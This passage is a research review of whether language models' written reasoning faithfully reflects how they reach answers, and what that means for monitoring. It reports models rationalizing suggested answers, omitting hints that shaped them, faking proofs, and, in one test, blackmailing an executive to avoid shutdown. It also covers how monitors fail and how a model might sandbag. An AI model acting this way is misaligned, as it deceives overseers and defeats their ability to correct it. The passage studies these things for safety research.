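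It would help to build directions for wrong answers in the same way, sorting the states by whether they make the model answer "C" when the correct answer is "B". If rotating towards the states that do so produced "C" about as reliably as the original directions produced "B", the directions would encode answers rather than solutions.

Arithmetic needs a separate explanation because the model still wrote out brief reasoning. On school mathematics problems, the rotation raised Llama's accuracy from 9% to 86%, but the model wrote an average of 39 tokens, including short working such as "$21 + $50 = $71". The task-wide average also raised accuracy, to 32%. That average combines hundreds of questions with different answers, so it can't have worked by containing each question's answer. It may have prompted the model to write out its working.

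### How close the evidence comes to a match

None of these experiments meets all three conditions and also compares the model's internal steps with the reasoning it wrote for the same question. The table includes Brauer and colleagues' comparison of equations solved immediately, with dots in place of written reasoning, and with written reasoning.

| Experiment | Same intermediate values | Compatible order | Predictable effect on the answer |
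|---|---|---|---|
| Dallas question (Anthropic) | Yes, Texas | Yes | Yes, Sacramento |
| Equations (Brauer and colleagues) | Yes | Yes | Partly. Copying all the filler states together gave the expected answer in 6% of cases. |
| Shared features (Wang and colleagues) | Not tested | Not tested | Partly. Removing features made the answer less likely. |
| Reasoning states in direct answers (Mehrafarin and Konstas) | Not tested | Not tested | No. The researchers changed whole states, not single values. |

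The Dallas experiment meets all three conditions for an obvious derivation, but Anthropic did not compare that derivation with one Claude had written. Brauer and colleagues compared written and unwritten solutions but did not change the intermediate values one at a time.

A full match on one question could still be a coincidence. Claude's explanation of 36 + 59 suggests that a model may write the textbook steps whatever it does internally. Those steps would match the internal ones on the Dallas question, because both go through Texas, but not on the addition. Written steps are good evidence of how a model reached its answer only if they change when the internal route changes.

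In *Mapping Faithful Reasoning in Language Models*, Li, Damianou and colleagues (2025) tested the reverse influence, that of the text on the internal states. They tracked how strongly Qwen 3-4B's activations represented safety as it reasoned about requests to a music assistant, and inserted flawed steps halfway through. The internal signal shifted for several steps when the model seemed to rely on its reasoning, and only briefly otherwise. Some difference was likely because the researchers had sorted the cases by whether errors in the reasoning affected the model's output.

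Researchers could test whether the written steps match the internal ones by replacing Texas with California in the activations before the model starts writing. If the model then wrote that Dallas is in California and answered "Sacramento", the text and the answer would both depend on the change. If it wrote that Dallas is in Texas but still answered "Sacramento", the written steps would differ from the ones that the model used to reach its answer.

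## When reasoning is bent to support an answer

Swapping Texas for California before a model starts writing would show whether its text follows its internal steps. Researchers can test for rationalization in a similar way. They change the model's answer without giving the model a good reason to change it, for example by altering its activations, adding a hint to the question or reversing the order of two names in the question. Then they check whether the written reasoning changes to fit the new answer.

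### Steering towards the wrong answer

Cox first tested Gemma 2 9B, a small Google model, on yes-or-no questions such as whether a sentence about sports is plausible. Cox applied probes to the model's activations at the last token before the written reasoning. On three of the four tasks, the probes predicted the final answer with an AUC above 0.9. The AUC is the probability that a probe scores a random "yes" case above a random "no" case, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1.

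In 2026, Cox and colleagues extended the experiment to five small models. They gave each probe a direction *w*, the difference between two averages:

*w* = average activations before "yes" answers − average activations before "no" answers

The more closely a new activation vector points along *w*, the more strongly the probe predicts "yes". The researchers shuffled which option letter meant "yes", so the probes could not succeed by detecting which letter the model planned to answer. The table gives the results for Gemma 2 9B.

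| Task | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | AUC before reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting anachronisms | 87% | 88% | 0.999 |
| Judging social behavior | 90% | 89% | 0.996 |
| Plausibility of sports sentences | 78% | 89% | 0.956 |
| Logical deduction | 65% | 90% | 0.878 |

The probe did worst on logical deduction, such as working out the order of three books on a shelf. Reasoning also helped most on that task, so the model probably reached many of those answers while writing. The other four models also had their lowest AUC on this task.

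To test whether the early answer affects the final one, the researchers took questions that a model had answered correctly and steered it towards the opposite answer. At every token the model wrote, they added a multiple of *w* to its activations at one layer:

new activations = old activations + α*w*

A larger α means a stronger push, and a negative α pushes towards "no". Any strong push can disrupt a model, and a model that is only guessing would change about half of its answers to yes-or-no questions. The researchers therefore also pushed equally hard in random directions at right angles to *w*. Pushing along *w* changed more answers than pushing in random directions in every model and task. The difference was clearest in the two largest models, where the random pushes changed fewer answers.

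### What the steered models wrote

In the first experiment, Cox had GPT-4 sort 69 of Gemma's steered responses about sports. In 34 of them, the premises were true but the answer did not follow. For example, Gemma wrote that Amari Cooper is a football player and that penalty kicks are part of soccer, then concluded that he could plausibly have scored one. In 31 others, Gemma stated something false that supported its answer. For example, it wrote that De'Aaron Fox is a basketball player and that bicycle kicks are common in basketball, then concluded that a sentence about him scoring one was plausible.

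Ignoring true premises is bypassed reasoning, because the push changed the answer without going through the text. Inventing a premise looks like rationalized reasoning, because the push also changed the text, which then supported a wrong answer that the model had no good reason to give.

The 2026 results are less clear. GPT-5-mini sorted a random sample of 200 responses in which steering had produced a wrong answer, drawn from all the models, tasks and steering strengths. It found 47 with a false premise that supported the answer and 40 with true premises that did not. In another 108, the steered model stated something false and then drew a conclusion that did not follow from it. These incoherent responses became more common as steering grew stronger, so many of them probably came from damage to the model rather than from reasoning bent to support an answer. GPT-5-mini was also a somewhat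 unreliable judge, giving 81.5% of the responses the same label when it sorted them again.

Cox and colleagues sorted only responses in which steering changed the answer, so the counts describe how models reason after steering succeeds, not how often it succeeds. The excluded responses, in which the model kept its right answer, may include some where the reasoning overcame the steering, as redundant reasoning would.

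The steering also continued at every token. The student who remembers a wrong answer can discover the mistake by working through the steps. But if someone whispers the wrong answer to her throughout the exam, including while she writes the last line, she might give in even if she would have corrected a wrong first guess. Similarly, steering while the model states its answer could by itself explain why models ignored their own premises. The researchers acknowledge that they can't separate this from an effect on the early answer, and they suggest stopping the steering just before the model states its answer.

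### A wrong answer or a wrong belief

Steering may have changed the model's beliefs as well as its answer, which would also explain the invented premises. If steering made the model believe that bicycle kicks belong to basketball, its reasoning about De'Aaron Fox would be honest but mistaken.

Cox thought this unlikely, mainly because of the answers that changed from "implausible" to "plausible". A general tendency to deny things could turn "plausible" into "implausible", since the model could reject any premise. Making a false pairing plausible takes more coordination, because the model has to give the player and the action the same sport. The false premises also involved many different sports, so steering was not just biasing the model toward one sport. Cox concluded that the model was probably planning its premises to fit the answer.

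A later result makes this argument less convincing. When Cox and colleagues translated the probe directions into words, they mostly found general concepts, such as "impossible" for the anachronism task, rather than labels for answers. The direction for sports might represent something like "these two things belong together". If so, pushing a model in this direction after it has written that Fox plays basketball would make it more likely to write that a bicycle kick belongs to basketball, even if its reasoning was not directed at any final answer.

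Asking steered models about the premises separately would help decide between the two explanations. If a steered model wrote that bicycle kicks are not part of basketball when asked directly, but wrote that they are when judging the sentence about Fox, it would be misstating the fact to fit the answer. If it made the same mistake both times, the steering had probably changed its belief.

### Multiple-choice questions and reasoning models

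*Inducing post-hoc chain-of-thought reasoning in LLMs* (ICML 2026) found a similar effect in three families of models. As a model reads the options, its activations at the end of each option's text and at the punctuation after it encode how correct that option seems. Steering the activations along this "correctness direction" made models invent reasoning for whichever option the researchers chose. The effect was weaker on questions that need step-by-step mathematics.

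This signal concerns whether an option is correct rather than whether a sentence is generally plausible, so it is closer to an early answer than Cox's directions are. But when a model comes to represent option C as correct, its representation of the facts relevant to C may also have changed.

A direction that tracks correctness may not control the model. In *ChainSearch* (2026), probes could detect whether a model's reasoning on an arithmetic task was correct, but steering along the directions they found did not consistently improve the reasoning.

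Steering also failed on GPT-OSS-20B, the only model Cox and colleagues tested that was trained to reason at length. Steering along the probe direction changed barely more answers than steering in random directions, even for anachronisms, where the AUC was above 0.9. The researchers suggest that such models depend less on their early answers and more on what they write, perhaps because training rewards text that leads to right answers. An early answer that a probe can read but that does not control the final answer would fit redundant reasoning. The method may also have been too weak for this model.

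### Hints that the reasoning leaves out

Hints are a more natural way to change a model's answer, because users often give them without meaning to. Turpin and colleagues gave an early demonstration of this in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). In one test, they reordered the options in the worked examples so that the right answer was always A. Cues like this strongly influenced the models' explanations, which argued for the answer the cue suggested without mentioning the cue.

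Chua and Evans later reported in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) that reasoning models mention such cues significantly more often than other models do. Estimates of how often they do so vary widely. In *Lie to Me* (2026), DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged the hint in 74.8% of the responses that the hint had influenced. *Lie to Me* cites 39% as the corresponding figure from a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues. To explain the difference, it suggests that its hints were more explicit, that its definition of acknowledging a hint was broader, and that the model may have changed between the studies. Cox and colleagues summarize Chen's results across models as an acknowledgment rate of less than 20%.

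These rates measure disclosure. To tell whether a hint affected the reasoning itself, researchers also need to know what the model would have answered without it. In *Catching rationalization in the act*, Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) asked three small models each question without a hint, then again with a hint for each option. They call a response motivated if the model switched to the suggested option, resistant if it kept its own answer, and aligned if it would have chosen the suggested option anyway. Motivated and aligned responses can contain the same kind of text and end in the same answer.

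The most effective of the three hints was a conversation in which the model appeared to have already given an answer and the user asked it to explain its reasoning. This comes close to asking for a rationalization, so the result mainly shows that the models could write one. Attributing the answer to an expert had less effect, and putting it in a tag that looked hidden had the least. Models resisted hints most often on algebra problems and followed them much more often on commonsense questions, where it is easier to argue for several options.

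The researchers then set aside responses that mentioned the hint and trained probes on the rest. Before the model had written a word, a probe could predict whether it would switch to the suggested option, about as well as GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, could after reading all the reasoning. The model may have settled on the suggested answer before it started writing, or the probe may have detected that the model was unsure and therefore easier to sway while it reasoned.

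Another probe predicted which option the hint suggested. It succeeded at the start of the reasoning, did little better than chance in the middle and succeeded again near the end. In two of the three models, its accuracy at the end was above 86%, even when the final answer did not follow the hint. The models evidently still had the hint available when they answered, but that doesn't mean they used it.

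### Working backwards from a suggested answer

The clearest case of rationalization comes from a trace of Claude 3.5 Haiku's internal steps in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025). The model was asked to find the cosine of 23,423 and multiply it by 5, but it can't calculate that cosine directly. The user claimed to have worked the problem out by hand and gotten 4.

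Claude wrote that the cosine was 0.8, which leads neatly to 4. The trace indicates that it got 0.8 by working backwards. It combined the suggested 4 with the 5 that it was about to multiply by, and wrote the number that would connect them:

4 ÷ 5 = 0.8

The researchers tested this by suppressing the features for 4, 5 and dividing by 5. Each time, the model became less likely to write 0.8. They also changed the answer the user suggested, and Claude's reasoning consistently ended at the new one. If the suggestion had been 3, the same method would have given a cosine of 0.6.

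Checking the written number would not have exposed the rationalization. The cosine of 23,423 radians is about 0.755, so 0.8 happens to be right to one decimal place. The evidence comes from the trace and from Claude also reaching other answers when they were suggested.

On the problem with the square root of 0.64, by contrast, Claude always worked out that the square root of 64 is 8, whatever answer the user suggested. It always ended with the right answer, though it sometimes second-guessed itself first. So although the model could rationalize a suggested answer when it had no way to calculate the right one, it corrected wrong suggestions when it could do the calculation.

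An invented step is not always a rationalization. When Claude was given the cosine problem without a suggested answer, it claimed to have used a calculator, which it did not have. The trace showed no sign of a real calculation, and the model seemed to be guessing. The claim misdescribed how Claude got its number, but it didn't support an answer chosen in advance.

Lindsey and colleagues describe these examples as somewhat artificial and say they had a clear idea beforehand of what they would find. Their method gives satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they try. It also can't explain why Claude paid attention to the suggestion. The case shows that a model can work backwards in this way, but not how often it does.

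### The same answer to opposite questions

Some biases appear without any hint. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2026) asked models pairs of questions such as "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?". One pair was about the Ajay River in India and the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. When asked whether the river lies south of the salt flat, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash reasoned that India is in the Northern Hemisphere and Argentina in the Southern, and answered no.

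The same argument should have led the model to answer yes when asked whether the salt flat lies south of the river. Instead, the model wrote that "south of" has no practical meaning for places on different continents, and again answered no. It answered no in 198 of 200 attempts at the first question and 126 of 200 at the second.

Such pairs are much stronger evidence of a problem than matching answers with and without reasoning. If a model answers "radon" both times, a sound derivation could explain the match. But sound reasoning can't lead to "no" on both questions about the river and the salt flat, so at least one of the two texts must support a false answer. The questions are also ordinary, and the researchers did not insert mistakes into the reasoning or change the activations.

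Models also make random mistakes, so a single contradiction proves little. The researchers collected ten responses to each question and counted a pair only if it met three conditions. The model's accuracy on the two questions had to differ by at least 50 percentage points. Its answers to the whole group of similar questions, such as those comparing the lengths of books, had to lean towards yes or no by at least 5%. The right answer to the question with lower accuracy had to go against that leaning.

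| Model | Share of 4,834 pairs that met the conditions |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.49% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.42% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 6.54% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.84% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 | 0.45% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.37% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.14% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking | 0.04% |

The lowest figure represents two pairs. It rose slightly when the researchers let the model think for up to 64,000 tokens instead of 1,024. The model often replied that it did not have enough information under the smaller limit, but sometimes invented reasons to answer yes or no under the larger one.

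Poorly worded questions inflated the results in earlier versions of the study, which reported rates of 3.2 to 19.6%. After better filtering, the researchers estimate that about 2% of the data is still ambiguous. That is higher than the rate for the most consistent models, so ambiguity could explain some of their few cases, but not most of GPT-4o-mini's.

#### Different facts or different arguments

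Arcuschin and colleagues call this behavior implicit post-hoc rationalization, but they acknowledge that the wording of a question may instead affect which facts a model recalls. For example, a model might recall a different release date for the same film depending on which film the question mentions first, and then base its answer on that date. In that case, its reasoning would be biased rather than rationalized.

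The researchers compared the two texts to see how far different recall could explain the results. For a typical model, 52% of the flagged pairs contained only inconsistent facts, which different recall might explain. It can't explain the 18% in which the model used the same facts but changed its argument, as Gemini did with the river and the salt flat. The researchers also found that probes could partly detect the leaning towards yes or no before the reasoning began.

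They argue that even the inconsistent facts point to rationalization, because the model gives the right value in one text and a wrong value that supports its answer in the other. This evidence is less decisive than it sounds, since they flagged a pair of questions only if the model did well on one and badly on the other, and a false date will usually support the false answer that follows it.

### A tilted argument or a settled answer

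*Thought Branches* bases a different account of what hints do on the experiment with the professor's opinion, in which a hint's influence persisted after researchers copied the reasoning into a prompt without the hint. The model, a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, did not immediately correct the copied reasoning.

*Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* explains how this could work. At each sentence, a model chooses which fact to bring up, how to phrase it and whether to reconsider. A sentence that favors the professor's option might have a 5% chance of appearing without the hint and 10% with it. Over thirty sentences, small changes like this could add up to a different answer. The hint also made the model reconsider less, and the word "Wait" appeared 30% less often.

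On this account, the reasoning is biased and not rationalized, because the hint influences the text without determining the answer in advance. The copying experiment alone can't confirm this, since text generated to justify a predetermined answer could have the same effect.

Comparing runs of the same prompt gives better evidence. The model's activations are the same in every run until it writes its first word, and the runs diverge only because the software picks tokens partly at random. If the answer is already settled before the first word, nearly every run should reach it. Gemini answered no to one question in 198 of 200 runs, which could have come from a settled answer. It answered no to another in only 126 of 200 runs, so that answer could not have been settled in advance. The model was leaning towards no, but the answer in each run also depended on what it happened to write.

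By this standard, most hints do not settle the answer in advance. The researchers report that hints usually fail, and the full-sized DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer only 4 to 15% of the time. For *Thought Branches*, they selected questions on which the hint made the model choose the hinted option more often, by as little as 10 percentage points. An answer could still become settled a few sentences into a run, and the model might rationalize it from then on.

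Another way to tell them apart would be to replace one misleading sentence in the text with an accurate one. If the hint has only biased the argument, the correction should make the suggested answer less likely. If the answer is already settled, the model should find another way to support it, much as GPT-OSS-20B subtracted 325 to bring an altered sum back to the result it already had.

#### Stated reasons and actual influences

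The same questions arise when a model judges people. *Thought Branches* had Qwen3-8B decide whether to interview job candidates whose resumes were identical except for names suggesting different genders and ethnicities. The model's reasoning almost never mentions gender or ethnic bias. Yet the name affected which points the model raised, such as whether a candidate was too senior for the job. On average, these points statistically accounted for 77.5% of the difference in decisions between Black women and White men, although the link was significant for only five of the eight resumes. This suggests that much of the bias passes through the written reasoning. But the same pattern could appear if the name first made the model favor rejection and the model then looked for reasons.

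The reason a model states sometimes has little effect on what it does. In a test where an AI agent could avoid being shut down by blackmailing an executive, four reasoning models sometimes wrote that their survival mattered more than other ethical considerations. When researchers regenerated the reasoning until it contained no such statement, the chance of blackmail barely changed. Sentences in which the models planned the blackmail had more influence.

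The researchers conclude that the statements about survival work more like rationalizations than causes. In the terms used here, the experiment shows that these sentences are largely bypassed, but not that the models wrote them to justify a decision already made. The researchers also say their method can't rule out that a concern for survival affected the models' decision without appearing in the text.

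### From wrong answers to right ones

Most of this evidence concerns answers that are wrong or that someone else chose. When a model already has the right answer to an easy question, the facts support that answer, so the model doesn't need to distort them. This leaves open whether it would have distorted them if its early answer had been wrong.

Cox's steering experiments are the most relevant because they started from questions that the models had answered correctly. Gemma 2 9B could answer nearly 90% of those about anachronisms and social behavior without any reasoning. The experiments show that altering a model's internal state at every token can change its arguments even on easy questions. They don't show that an ordinary wrong guess would have the same effect.

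There is also evidence that models can change their early answers to easy questions. In the anachronism task, probes could predict all five models' answers almost perfectly before the reasoning began, yet misleading reasoning changed more than half of those answers. Cox and colleagues describe such answers as held "defeasibly", meaning that the model will change them when given an argument against them. Claude did not accept a wrong result for the square root, which also suggests that an answer is harder to impose when the model can easily check it.

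Models sometimes write bad arguments for right answers, but the best examples involve hard questions. Arcuschin and colleagues gave six models problems from the Putnam competition, a difficult mathematics contest for students. One problem was to find the whole numbers *n* for which the equation 2*a*ⁿ + 3*b*ⁿ = 4*c*ⁿ has solutions in positive whole numbers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave the right answer, only *n* = 1, without proving it. It tried one set of numbers for *n* = 2, which failed, and then wrote that "careful examination" had ruled out every *n* above 1.

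When the researchers reran problems that had produced such shortcuts, shortcuts reappeared 65% of the time, compared with 18.8% for problems in general. Models trained to reason took fewer shortcuts than comparable models without that training. Claude may have guessed or remembered the answer, then made it look as if it had been proved. On an easy question, it could have written a real proof with little extra effort.

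The accuracy figures for Gemma 2 9B roughly indicate how often reasoning corrects wrong early answers when the model isn't steered. On logical deduction, the model got about 35% of questions wrong without reasoning and 10% wrong with it, so reasoning must have corrected at least 70% of the wrong direct answers. On anachronisms and social behavior, the error rate stayed at 10 to 13% with or without reasoning. Reasoning either corrected few mistakes on these tasks or introduced about as many as it corrected.

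This might mean that the model bends its reasoning to support wrong answers on questions that are usually easy for it, in line with the finding that answers change less when the initial belief is strong. But the model may also lack the relevant facts, such as when smartphones appeared or which behavior people disapprove of, in which case reasoning that isn't bent to support an answer would repeat the mistake. Researchers could test this by asking it separately about the facts behind each wrong answer. If it stated them correctly when asked but misstated them in its reasoning, it would be bending the reasoning to support its answer.

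## What each reading means for monitoring

Someone who oversees a deployed model has its written reasoning, actions and answer, but can't question it separately about every fact in that reasoning. They usually need to know something specific, such as whether a software agent is about to delete a customer's files, and rarely need a full account of how the model reached its answer.

Monitorability is "a monitor's ability to accurately predict a specified property of an agent's actions", a definition that *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues, 2026) takes from Guan and colleagues. The monitor can be a person but is usually another language model. How monitorable a text is depends on the property, the monitor and what else the monitor can see.

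Unfaithful reasoning can still be monitorable. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) reports that models that exploit a flaw in a test often write something like "Let's hack" first. That line is a useful warning even if the model would have cheated without writing it. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) treats monitorability as a weaker requirement than complete faithfulness.

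A monitor can also fail when the reasoning is faithful. Anwar and colleagues point out that a text may lack the information the monitor needs or contain it in a form that is hard to understand, and that a monitor may make the wrong prediction even when the information is clear.

### Influence, process and outcome

Guan and colleagues test three types of property, called influence, process and outcome, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives examples of each. Influence properties concern why the model acted as it did. For example, the monitor might have to work out whether a hint added to a question affected the answer. Process properties concern the steps the model took, including whether it used a theorem that every solution requires. Outcome properties concern what the output does, including whether the model's code cheats on its tests.

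A monitor can do well on one type and badly on another. Suppose a model deliberately fails a test of its abilities. Its wrong answers are harmless in themselves, but its reason for giving them is alarming. A monitor could predict every wrong answer without discovering that reason.

OpenAI scores a monitor by multiplying the share of positive cases it detects by the share of negative cases it clears. A monitor that flags everything scores zero. A hypothetical monitor that detects 80% of cheating runs and clears 90% of honest runs would score 0.72.

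### What a reader learns from each kind of reasoning

| Kind of reasoning | What a reader can learn | What a reader can miss | If the model stopped writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redundant | A valid derivation of the answer | Internal steps that differ from the written ones | The model could still give the same answer, and the monitor would see only its actions |
| Bypassed | Perhaps the answer, if the text leads up to it | Whatever produced the answer | The answer would stay the same |
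| Rationalized | The answer and an argument for it | Why the model settled on that answer | The model would probably give the same answer without the misleading argument |
| Biased | The argument that produced the answer | The factor that tilted the argument | The answer might change |
| Necessary | At least some of the steps the answer required | Influences that needed no steps of their own | The model would fail the task |

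Necessary reasoning can also be biased, because a model can need its reasoning and still let an unmentioned factor tilt it.

Redundant reasoning is still informative to a monitor. The sentences about Tesla, for example, give a reader a derivation to check, though its steps may differ from the model's internal ones, as in Claude's account of 36 + 59. The larger problem is that the model could leave the reasoning out and still get the answer right.

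OpenAI's results for GPT-6 Astra fit this description. Monitors that read only the model's reasoning did worse with Astra than with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, mostly because Astra wrote less reasoning and more often wrote little or none. The gap narrowed when both models wrote at length. Astra could also do far more tasks with reasoning switched off than earlier models could. OpenAI did not test whether the reasoning was redundant on each task, but the pattern suggests that Astra's reasoning helps a monitor when it is written, and that Astra often doesn't need it.

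If a model stops writing out its reasoning, a monitor can still check the model's actions. OpenAI expects these to reveal many kinds of highly destructive behavior. But a deliberate failure and an honest mistake can look the same when judged by actions alone, so losing the written reasoning harms monitoring most when the goal is to find out why a model did something.

Optional reasoning text is better evidence of misbehavior than of good behavior. "Let's hack" counts against a model even if it didn't need to write those words. But finding nothing suspicious in the text is only weak reassurance if the model could have done the suspicious part in its activations, as Korbak and colleagues acknowledge.

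Bypassed reasoning doesn't influence the answer, but it may still help predict it, because the model may have worked out the answer first and then written text that leads up to it. Such text is a poor guide to how the model reached its answer and what influenced it, and it can also mislead about the outcome. In tests of a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, Anwar and colleagues found partial reasoning in which the model planned to comply with a harmful request, followed by an answthat did not comply. The model may have ignored its plan or revised it later in the text, but a monitor that read only the plan would have raised a false alarm.

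Rationalized reasoning can mislead even when complete and fluent. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes that a language model rate each text for legibility and for coverage, which is whether the text contains all the reasoning needed to reach the answer. An account that put Tesla's birth in 1863 and concluded "gold" could get full marks for both, unless the rater checked the date. The ratings don't measure whether the conclusion came before the argument.

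A reader of that account would correctly expect the model to answer "gold", but would be wrong about why. Barez and colleagues call rationalization of this kind "actively misleading", but they describe text that leaves out an internal shortcut as "lossy, not false" and useful if someone validates it.

In OpenAI's Patient Opinion test, a change to a health question shifted Astra's answers, but its reasoning gave what OpenAI calls an "independent-looking rationale". This lowered Astra's monitorability even when it wrote at length. The reasoning could have been rationalized or biased, and the test does not distinguish the two. But Astra's final answers cited the change more often than Sol's did, so a monitor that saw only the final answers did better with Astra than with Sol.

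Biased reasoning produces the answer, so a reader can follow many of the steps and use the reasoning to predict the outcome. To find the hidden influence, an overseer has to compare many responses with and without the suspected factor, as researchers did with the names on resumes. If the model answered without writing out its reasoning, the bias might disappear along with the reasoning, or it might affect the answer directly.

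### Why hard tasks should be easier to monitor

Korbak and colleagues base their case for monitoring on the depth argument. The most severe harms, such as a model copying itself out of its developer's control, probably take more planning than a model can do without writing out its reasoning. Models learn from human writing, so by default people can understand what they write.

Korbak and colleagues distinguish a model's need to think out loud from its propensity to do so, which may lead it to write down reasoning it could have done internally. A monitor can benefit from both, but the propensity could fade as training changes. They say it is unclear how much each has contributed to monitoring's success so far.

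Emmons and colleagues made a similar distinction in a 2025 paper. Bürger and colleagues report that Emmons's team argued that monitoring had failed earlier on tasks where the reasoning was not necessary, so the text could have been a rationalization of an answer the model had already computed. The team also argued that reasoning became monitorable when it was necessary, and they found monitoring close to perfect in their own experiments.

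Korbak and colleagues acknowledge gaps in the argument. The text may contain only the harmless part of the reasoning, and some dangerous actions may require little reasoning, especially as people give AI systems more high-stakes work.

### Four levels of necessity

Bürger and colleagues also point out that a model may need its reasoning for the task but not for what the monitor is looking for. They therefore replace the division into necessary and unnecessary reasoning with four levels, each stricter than the one before. In their main example, a model diagnoses patients and a monitor has to detect whether the patient's age influenced the diagnosis. They also imagine a model that cheats on a programming task.

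| Level | What the model needs its reasoning for | Diagnosis example | Cheating example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Possibly nothing | The model may be able to make the diagnosis immediately | Both the task and the cheat are simple |
| 1 | Reaching the answer | The model has to convert laboratory values into familiar units, but can then take age into account in one forward pass | The task is hard, but the cheat only requires copying the expected test results into the code |
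| 2 | Processing the monitored property, which it can't handle separately from the reasoning | Age subtly biases the conversion and comparison of evidence throughout | The model considers cheating in passing, but no step is specifically about it |
| 3.m | Processing the property in at least *m* consecutive forward passes devoted mainly to it | The model has to think about age for a long stretch | The cheat itself takes long planning |

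At Level 1, the model must write out its reasoning to solve a hard task, but that reasoning may not mention age or cheating. A monitor could see pages of necessary reasoning that include nothing about what it is meant to detect.

### Measuring unmentioned influence

To find out how often this happens, Bürger and colleagues compare how often a model gives a chosen answer, such as the correct diagnosis, with and without one attribute of the patient in the prompt. Suppose that it gives the answer in 50% of attempts when the prompt includes the patient's sex and in 30% when it doesn't (these figures are invented). Out of 100 attempts with the attribute, 50 reach the answer. If at most 30 of those could have done so without its influence, it must have influenced at least 20:

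minimum influenced share = (0.50 − 0.30) / 0.50 = 0.4

The share of answers that change when a piece of information is removed corresponds to what epidemiologists call the excess fraction. The share that the information influenced may be higher. For example, a model might use a laboratory value whenever it is available, yet reach the same diagnosis from other evidence half the time when it is not. Removing the value would then change only 50% of the answers, although the value had influenced all of them.

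The researchers then measure how often the reasoning treats the attribute as a reason for the answer. Repeating the patient's sex in an opening summary doesn't count. If 5% of the responses with the chosen answer pass this test, then

monitorability score = 0.05 / 0.4 = 0.125

The maximum score is 1, and a lower score means the reasoning acknowledges the attribute less often than it must have mattered. In this example, the reasoning acknowledges it at most an eighth as often as it should.

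The score describes a set of responses and can't show which ones the attribute influenced. A model picks its words partly at random, so its answer to a single prompt might change when the attribute is removed even if the attribute had no influence on the answer.

To test for Level 1, Bürger and colleagues make the model answer at once and measure the probability of the chosen answer. They count the reasoning as necessary only if that probability is below 0.01. This rules out cases where the model had the answer before it started to write, but not cases where it worked out the answer halfway through its reasoning and used the rest to defend it. They also did not add filler tokens, which might have let the model find some of these answers without a derivation.

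### Diagnoses that needed reasoning

In the main experiment, Qwen3-8B, a small open model, sorted patients into ten thyroid conditions using 22 attributes. For each attribute, the researchers sampled up to 2,000 responses per patient with the attribute and as many without it. They used one half of the responses to choose the cases with a clear effect and the other half to calculate the scores, because if a case looked strong partly by luck, the same luck would otherwise distort its score.

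Two attributes stood out among correct responses with necessary reasoning: the patient's sex, which influenced at least 19% of them, and an entry called "query on thyroxine" (a thyroid hormone), which influenced at least 24%. The reasoning almost never acknowledged either, so both scores were close to zero. These percentages are averages over only those patients for whom the attribute changed the rate of correct answers by more than 8 percentage points.

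A second medical task, with 48 possible conditions, gave similar results for sex and age. On a task of guessing an athlete's Olympic sport, the reasoning also seemed to understate the host city's influence, but that result was not statistically significant.

Bürger and colleagues included a standard hint test for comparison and expected models to choose the hinted option even without reasoning. Qwen3-8B did. But two other small models chose the hinted option on some questions only after reasoning, and they often didn't mention the hint on those questions either. An answer settled before the reasoning began can't explain those cases. Instead, the hint seems to have influenced the reasoning as it developed.

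#### Where the influence enters

The model might have used its reasoning to interpret the laboratory values and then added the effect of sex at the end. To check, the researchers took reasoning the model had written without the attribute and found the earliest point after which its forced answer no longer changed. They then added the attribute to the prompt, kept the reasoning and its stored internal states fixed, and asked for the answer at that point.

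If the attribute could affect the answer separately from the reasoning, adding it later should have changed the answer about as much as including it from the start. For one of the ten conditions, the effect of adding it later was only about 7% as large for sex and 14% as large for the thyroxine entry. Most of the influence therefore seems to pass through the reasoning, which puts these failures at Level 2 or above. In this report's terms, the reasoning was probably biased.

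The test depends on choosing a point in the text after the model has done enough work to reach the diagnosis but before it has written the diagnosis down.

The unmentioned influence may be benign. Bürger and colleagues suggest that normal laboratory ranges may differ between men and women, and the model may apply the right range without saying why. It may also lean towards a diagnosis without any explicit step, or reason about the patient's sex internally and leave it out of the text. They add that these explanations could apply equally well when reasoning isn't necessary, which researchers have usually assumed to be rationalization.

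#### The untested level

Bürger and colleagues expect reasoning to become monitorable at Level 3.m if *m* is large enough. They think the experiments by Emmons and colleagues were very likely at this level, which would explain why monitoring worked there and failed on the thyroid task. But they have not tested this hypothesis or said how large *m* has to be. Even a long stretch of computation about age would not guarantee that the model writes about age, because models can compute over unrelated tokens.

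The hypothesis also assumes that the reasoning is legible, that training doesn't directly shape it, and that the model has little control over it. The last assumption may already be doubtful, because OpenAI reports that Astra can control its reasoning much better than earlier models could.

The evidence for Levels 1 and 2 comes from harmless tasks and from models with at most 31 billion parameters. The score counts any attribute with a clear effect as important enough to mention, although the attribute might change the answer only in close cases. Unlike OpenAI's score, it has no penalty for false alarms, so a model that cited every attribute as a reason would get a perfect score.

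### What follows in practice

Developers should test whether a model can carry out the behavior they worry about without written reasoning, not only whether it can complete the surrounding task that way. A model may need an hour of written reasoning to finish a programming task but none to decide to cheat on it. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) similarly calls for developers to test which dangerous capabilities a model has without written reasoning before they rely on monitoring to argue that a system is safe.

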